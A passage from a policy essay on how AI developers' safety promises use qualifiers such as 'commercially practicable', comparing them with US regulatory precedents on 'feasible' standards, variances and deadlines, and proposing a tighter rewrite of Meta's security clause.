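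The episode shows that a leading developer can stop part of its work for two weeks and still compete. It is much weaker evidence that a developer could do the same for six months, which a hard security problem might require. OpenAI also continued other work, including smaller training runs. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety non-profit Fathom told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend partly on market pressures. He also thought OpenAI would have lost more researchers without the pause, so competition for staff may sometimes favour caution.

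OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for models above a certain capability. In its announcement, the company estimates that this takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. That estimate is more useful for future disputes than the pause itself, because a competitor of similar size that called such monitoring commercially impracticable would have to explain why it could not devote a share of computing power that OpenAI had accepted.

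### Promises outside the legal framework

These policies may matter less in court than their wording suggests, because companies have begun to write separate documents for regulators. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identifies as its frontier AI framework under California law. The *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of the company's approach and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic likewise handles legal requirements in a *Frontier Compliance Framework* and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

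If a promise to halt development appears only in the voluntary document, the Attorney General might be unable to enforce it under SB 53. This weakens any similar claim about conduct after May 2026 but does not settle the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February. The voluntary promises are still public statements, so California's older laws on deception can apply to them.

A company can reasonably have two documents, because it may be willing to publish an ambitious plan only if missing a goal does not lead to a fine. Anthropic's roadmap depends on that freedom. But a reader who finds a strong promise in a safety policy now has to check whether the company repeated it in the version the state can enforce.

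### How the written policies compare

Most companies had promised little even before the changes of 2026, judging by Stelling and colleagues' scores for twelve company policies. The 65 criteria covered identifying, analysing and reducing risks and governing the whole process, and the lowest score was 8%. Hardly any company had stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate. Without such a number, it is hard to tell whether a company has broken a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

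Most companies promise only that they "may consider" pausing, which gives them more freedom than either "commercially practicable" or a condition on competitors. A company can keep that promise just by thinking about a pause, whereas Meta at least has to find that a protection is impracticable, and OpenAI has to confirm that a competitor's release has changed the risks.

The scores are an imperfect guide to safety. The criteria come from industries such as aviation, where engineers know far more about how things fail, so a low score may partly reflect an immature science. The study appeared in 2025, so Anthropic's leading score is for the policy that still contained the promise to pause. Version 3.4 might do better on reporting and worse on stopping. An overall percentage could hide that change, even though the promise to stop might matter more than reporting if a model were truly dangerous.

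### From Seoul to the White House accord

The companies had once made the kind of joint promise that Anthropic's argument calls for. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds. The commitment made no exception for cost or for what competitors did. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

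The Seoul commitments let each company set its own thresholds and judge whether it had crossed them, so the promise was weaker than it sounds. Even so, the later policies are hard to reconcile with it. Google's statement that its protocols might depend on others and OpenAI's clause both add conditions that the Seoul text lacks. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain scenarios. Meta cited the Seoul commitments at the start of its 2025 framework but not in the introduction to the 2026 version.

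The Seoul commitments also suggest that a shared promise is not enough to solve the collective-action problem. The signatories had no common way to verify each other's compliance and faced no penalty for leaving. A company that expected the others to break the promise therefore had as much reason to continue development as if nobody had signed. According to eWeek, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have since signed a letter asking industry and government to pace frontier development jointly, but the letter does not bind their employers either.

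On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

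The measures announced so far concern how companies organise and check their work, whereas the Seoul text committed them to an outcome, keeping risk below a threshold or stopping development. An auditor can confirm that a safety team exists far more easily than that a model is safe. But independent auditors could also confirm that a company's rivals had adopted a burdensome safeguard, which the Seoul text gave no way to do, and the company might then accept it too.

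The strength of these commitments will depend largely on whether the January standards contain qualifiers. If the standards required all six companies to isolate dangerous tests, none could object that doing so would put it behind the other five. If they required isolation only where "commercially practicable", each company could again decide that it was not, unless the auditors had the authority to overrule it. Competition from developers outside the accord, including those in China, would still give the companies reason to be cautious about costly promises. Anthropic would also have to decide whether meeting the standards was enough for a rival to count as careful under Appendix A, since it promises to match its competitors only if all of them count as careful.

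## Drafting that limits a qualifier

If the January standards contain qualifiers, their drafters can borrow from older American laws that limited such words. Congress has defined "feasible" in a statute, made firms apply for exemptions, set deadlines with a narrow waiver, and required officials to rule out every alternative. Each method made the qualifier harder to use as an excuse, but each also had drawbacks.

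### A definition in the statute

The U.S. Congress' *Safe Drinking Water Act* (1974) requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set a health goal for each contaminant and an enforceable limit as close to that goal as is "feasible". Unlike the OSH Act, the amended text defines the word. A limit is feasible if water suppliers can meet it with the best technology that EPA finds available, "taking cost into consideration". EPA must have examined how well the technology works in the field, not only in a laboratory.

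This definition settles several points that judges had to work out for workplace law. EPA decides what is feasible, taking cost into account and using the best available technology as the standard. The definition is less demanding than the test for lead in one respect, because it doesn't cover technology that industry has yet to develop. It also doesn't specify how much cost is too much. EPA has traditionally asked what large city systems can afford.

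Congress added a minimum standard for treating synthetic organic chemicals, which include many pesticides and solvents. The Act declares that filtering with granular activated carbon is feasible, and any method that EPA treats as the best available must work at least as well. Suppliers can still choose another method, because EPA must list feasible technologies but may not require a particular one. An AI law could similarly declare isolated test networks feasible and accept any substitute that contains a model equally well.

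According to EPA, Congress changed the law in 1996 to let the agency set a weaker limit if the benefits of the feasible one would not justify its costs. EPA did so for arsenic in 2001, when it found a limit of 3 micrograms per litre feasible but chose 10. The definition of "feasible" let anyone see the concession by comparing the two numbers.

EPA must review its existing limits every six years, and no revision may reduce the protection of health. But the procedure for adding limits has been slow. EPA set no limit for a newly selected contaminant under the 1996 procedure until 2024, when it regulated several PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals. It decided in 2011 to regulate perchlorate, a chemical in rocket fuel, and reversed that decision in 2020, but a court threw out the reversal in 2023. The definition explains only part of the delay, because the law also requires EPA to show that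 a contaminant is a real concern and to analyse the costs and benefits of each possible limit.

Litigation continued because the definition covers only one part of the Act. Another section lets EPA require a treatment method instead of a numerical limit if measuring the contaminant is not "feasible". EPA did this for lead, and opponents argued that lead is easy to measure. In *American Water Works Ass'n v. EPA* (1994), the D.C. Circuit accepted EPA's broader reading of "feasible", partly because a single national limit for lead would not suit every water system.

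### Variances

Even a well-defined qualifier is part of the duty itself, so a firm can decide on its own that it is excused and wait to see whether anyone objects. Under a variance system, the rule binds every firm, and a firm that wants an exemption has to apply for one.

The OSH Act allows temporary variances for employers that need more time and permanent variances for those that want to protect workers in a different way. To get a permanent variance, an employer must prove that its workers will be as safe as they would be under the standard, and an argument about cost cannot replace that proof. Workers receive notice and can take part in a hearing. After six months, they can ask OSHA to change or revoke the variance.

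Several tunnelling contractors have used this procedure to get OSHA's permission to follow newer decompression schedules. These schedules set how slowly people who work in compressed air return to normal pressure, and the ones in OSHA's 1971 rule are outdated. Because OSHA had never updated the rule, each contractor had to apply separately, and OSHA had to publish and assess each application.

The drinking water law also uses variances to protect the national limit. Some small systems can get a variance if they cannot afford to comply. EPA may not relax the limit for everyone because of cost if its benefits justify the costs for large systems and for others that are unlikely to get a variance. High costs for small systems that can get variances therefore do not weaken the limit for large ones. An AI law could similarly give a small developer extra time without relaxing the rule for the largest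 companies.

### Car exhaust and the 1975 deadline

Congress was much stricter with carmakers. In 1970 it ordered them to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year, although the technology did not yet exist. EPA could grant one extra year only if four conditions were met, which the D.C. Circuit quoted in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The delay had to be essential to the public interest. The company had to have made "all good faith efforts" and "established" that effective technology was not available in time. Neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences nor EPA's other information could indicate otherwise.

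Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and International Harvester applied in 1972, and EPA refused. Carmakers and their suppliers had submitted data on 500 test vehicles. Only one had met the limits, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles for which a car had to comply. EPA therefore predicted whether a car would comply by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a factor for wear.

EPA's factor for Ford was about 0.8, which implied that the cars would get cleaner with age. The Academy had used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles would emit 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles under EPA's factor and 0.75 grams under the Academy's, so it would meet the limit of 0.41 grams only under EPA's.

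The statute put the burden of proof on the carmakers, but EPA still lost. The D.C. Circuit held that the companies had met their burden with test results, which were the only observed data. EPA could respond with a prediction that included improvements engineers would make in the two years before production, but it had to show that its method of prediction was reliable, and it had not. A clause that makes a company prove infeasibility may therefore achieve little if the company also runs all the tests.

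The judges also compared the two mistakes that EPA could make. An unnecessary extension would add little pollution, because the 1974 standards had already cut emissions substantially. An unjustified refusal could disrupt an industry on which about one American job in seven depended. It could also force EPA to relax the limit at the last minute. That would hurt Ford, which seemed to be ahead of General Motors and might have spent heavily to meet a standard that its rivals then escaped. The same comparison might favour the regulator when a rule protects a dangerous AI model from theft, because a company can still sell the model after a delay but cannot recover it once it is stolen.

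EPA reconsidered and granted the one-year delay in April 1973, with conditions. The U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) reproduces the agency's reasoning. EPA set interim limits at about half the level allowed in 1974. It set stricter limits for California, which bought about a tenth of new cars, so that every passenger car shipped there would need a catalytic converter, a device that cleans exhaust. Manufacturers could then learn to mass-produce converters before they had to fit them everywhere.

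The government kept postponing the deadline after that. As of 1975, the law required the full cut by 1977, according to the Congressional Record, and EPA was considering another one-year delay. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the government had delayed the standards three times, to 1978, and that industry still said it lacked technology that would both meet them and save fuel. In 1977 Congress postponed the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981, and weakened a separate limit on nitrogen oxides. EPA's *Milestones in Auto Emissions Control* (1994) records that new cars first met the amended standards in 1981, six years after the original date.

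Limiting the waiver to one year could not prevent these extensions because Congress could amend its own law, much as an AI company can amend its own policy. Yet catalytic converters appeared in 1975, and Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, concludes that carmakers would have been unlikely to tackle emissions without regulation. Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026) reports that today's cars are 99% cleaner than those of 1970. A missed deadline can still achieve a great deal if interim limits apply.

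The waiver also helped EPA learn what emission controls could achieve. Since 1969 a legal settlement had barred carmakers from sharing research on these controls, so outsiders knew little about what was possible. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes how EPA used technical assessments and hearings between 1972 and 1975 to find out. AI developers that had to apply for a waiver would similarly have to reveal what they had tried.

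### "Feasible and prudent" in Overton Park

Another way to limit a qualifier is to make the decision-maker rule out the alternatives. Under a 1966 law, the U.S. Secretary of Transportation may approve a road through a public park only if there is "no feasible and prudent alternative" and the project includes "all possible planning to minimize harm". Residents and conservation groups relied on this law in the Supreme Court case *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) to challenge a six-lane motorway that would have destroyed 26 acres of a Memphis park.

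The government accepted that "feasible" left it little discretion, since a route was infeasible only if sound engineering ruled it out. But it argued that "prudent" let the Secretary weigh the park against cost, safety and other interests. Justice Thurgood Marshall replied that the road would then nearly always go through the park, because the public already owns the land and nobody has to give up a home or business there. If those ordinary advantages counted as much as preserving the park, the law would have had no purpose. The Secretary could choose the park only if other routes presented "unique problems", such as costs of extraordinary magnitude.

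Isolating a dangerous AI test has the same kind of ordinary disadvantage, because it nearly always takes longer than running the test on the open internet. If a clause accepts ordinary delay as a reason, the developer will have that reason nearly every time. Marshall's approach would require something unusual about the particular test.

The case also shows why decision-makers need to record their reasons at the time. The Secretary, John Volpe, had approved the road without explaining why other routes were unsuitable. His lawyers filed sworn statements written for the lawsuit, which the Supreme Court rejected as after-the-fact rationalisations. The Court sent the case back for a review of the record that Volpe had when he decided.

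Volpe then rejected the route himself, and a later Secretary rejected another version of it. Tennessee abandoned the plan in January 1981, after the estimated cost had reached as much as $320 million with a tunnel, according to The Tennessee Magazine. After a decade of argument in Memphis, the park survived and the road was never built.

Elsewhere, judges disagreed about what could make an alternative imprudent. The Federal Highway Administration and Federal Transit Administration's *Parks, Recreation Areas, Wildlife and Waterfowl Refuges, and Historic Sites* (2008) recounts that some decisions protected parks but harmed other important environmental and social resources. In 2005 Congress ordered the government to clarify the test and created a simpler procedure for projects that would barely affect a park.

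Under the resulting definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), an alternative fails if it causes severe problems that "substantially" outweigh the importance of protecting the park. This brings back some weighing, but in the park's favour, much like gross disproportion in Britain. FHWA's *Feasible & Prudent* stresses that officials must select an alternative that passes the test.

### The case for flexible wording

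These devices all take time, but AI safeguards can change within months. A company that listed its safeguards in 2023 would have left out the classifiers that Anthropic later developed to block requests about biological weapons. A detailed clause could require an obsolete protection, or make engineers wait for permission to install a better one. The German judges in the Kalkar case had a similar reason for preferring an open phrase to a fixed list.

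Drafters who write rules early may also choose the wrong safeguard. As Johnson explains, a technology's effects are hard to foresee until people use it widely, and by then the technology is hard to change. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma. In 1970, for example, Congress expected its car standards to encourage new kinds of engine, but manufacturers met them largely by adding catalysts to the old kind.

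The car standards survived that mistake because they specified a result and a test and let engineers choose the method. AI safety has fewer agreed measurements, so its rules will have to name more methods, and drafters will have to update them. This argument supports flexibility about which safeguard a company uses, but not about who judges its excuses or whether it records its reasons.

### Rewriting Meta's clause

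Meta's promise of "security protections", "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", could keep its flexibility about methods and still be much harder to evade. A tighter version might read:

1. Meta will protect every Critical model with each measure on a list kept by an independent security auditor, whom Meta cannot dismiss during a two-year term. The auditor will update the list every six months and set a date for each new measure. Meta may use a stronger measure at any time without asking.
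2. Meta may omit a measure only if a typical frontier developer could not install it by the set date, or if its cost would threaten such a developer's survival. Ordinary delay and competitors' conduct are not reasons.
3. The auditor decides whether the exception applies and may run its own tests. Meta must prove its case, and the measure counts as feasible until it does.
4. Before omitting a measure, Meta will record the alternatives it considered, the test results, the costs and its reasons. It will not rely on other reasons later. It will publish a summary that leaves out details useful to attackers.
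5. While a measure is missing, Meta will install the most protective feasible substitute and give nobody outside the company access to the model.
6. Each exemption ends after six months unless Meta proves its case again.

Suppose one listed measure prevents any single employee from accessing a full copy of a model. Meta omits it, and an employee sells a Critical model to a foreign government. If the clause was in Meta's framework under SB 53, California could sue. Under the original wording, the state would probably have to prove that the measure was possible and affordable, largely using Meta's own files. Under the new wording, it would only have to show that the measure was on the list, its date had passed, and Meta had no valid exemption.

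| Part of the clause | What it would change in that dispute | What Meta could fairly object to |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Meta could not argue that the measure slowed its researchers or that rivals did without it | Foreign rivals may face no such rule, and a long delay can cost as much as equipment |
| Decision-maker | Meta's own opinion that the measure was impracticable would no longer be enough | Few auditors are qualified, and a thief could target the auditor |
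| Burden of proof | If the evidence was unclear, Meta would lose | It is hard to prove that something cannot be done |
| Written record | Meta's lawyers could not invent a reason after the theft | Staff may write defensively if they expect a court to read the file |
| Fallback | California could ask whether Meta used the best substitute, even if the exemption was valid | Hospitals or software companies might need the model to find flaws in their own systems |
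| Review date | An exemption from two years earlier would be no defence | New security hardware may take years to build, so six months could mean repeated paperwork |

The list weakens the objection about proof but does not fully answer it. Meta would have to explain only why it could not install particular measures, not prove that no better protection existed anywhere. The list could set a later date for hardware that takes years, with interim measures until then.

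The shortage of auditors is more serious. OSHA's rule on power-press sensors failed because nobody would certify them, and an auditor of AI security would take on greater liability. If no auditor would take the job, Meta would have no list to follow under the clause as written. A regulator could supply a short default list, which the auditor could then extend.

Meta has little reason to adopt such a clause on its own, because a stricter promise increases its legal risk under SB 53. Similar wording is more likely to come from a legislature or from a standard that several companies accept together.

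A few AI safety documents from 2025 and 2026 already use parts of this drafting, such as the early-search condition in the EU's Code of Practice and OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment it makes because of a competitor. Neither requires a company to prove to an outsider that a safeguard was infeasible or sets a date when the excuse expires, but the January standards could do both.
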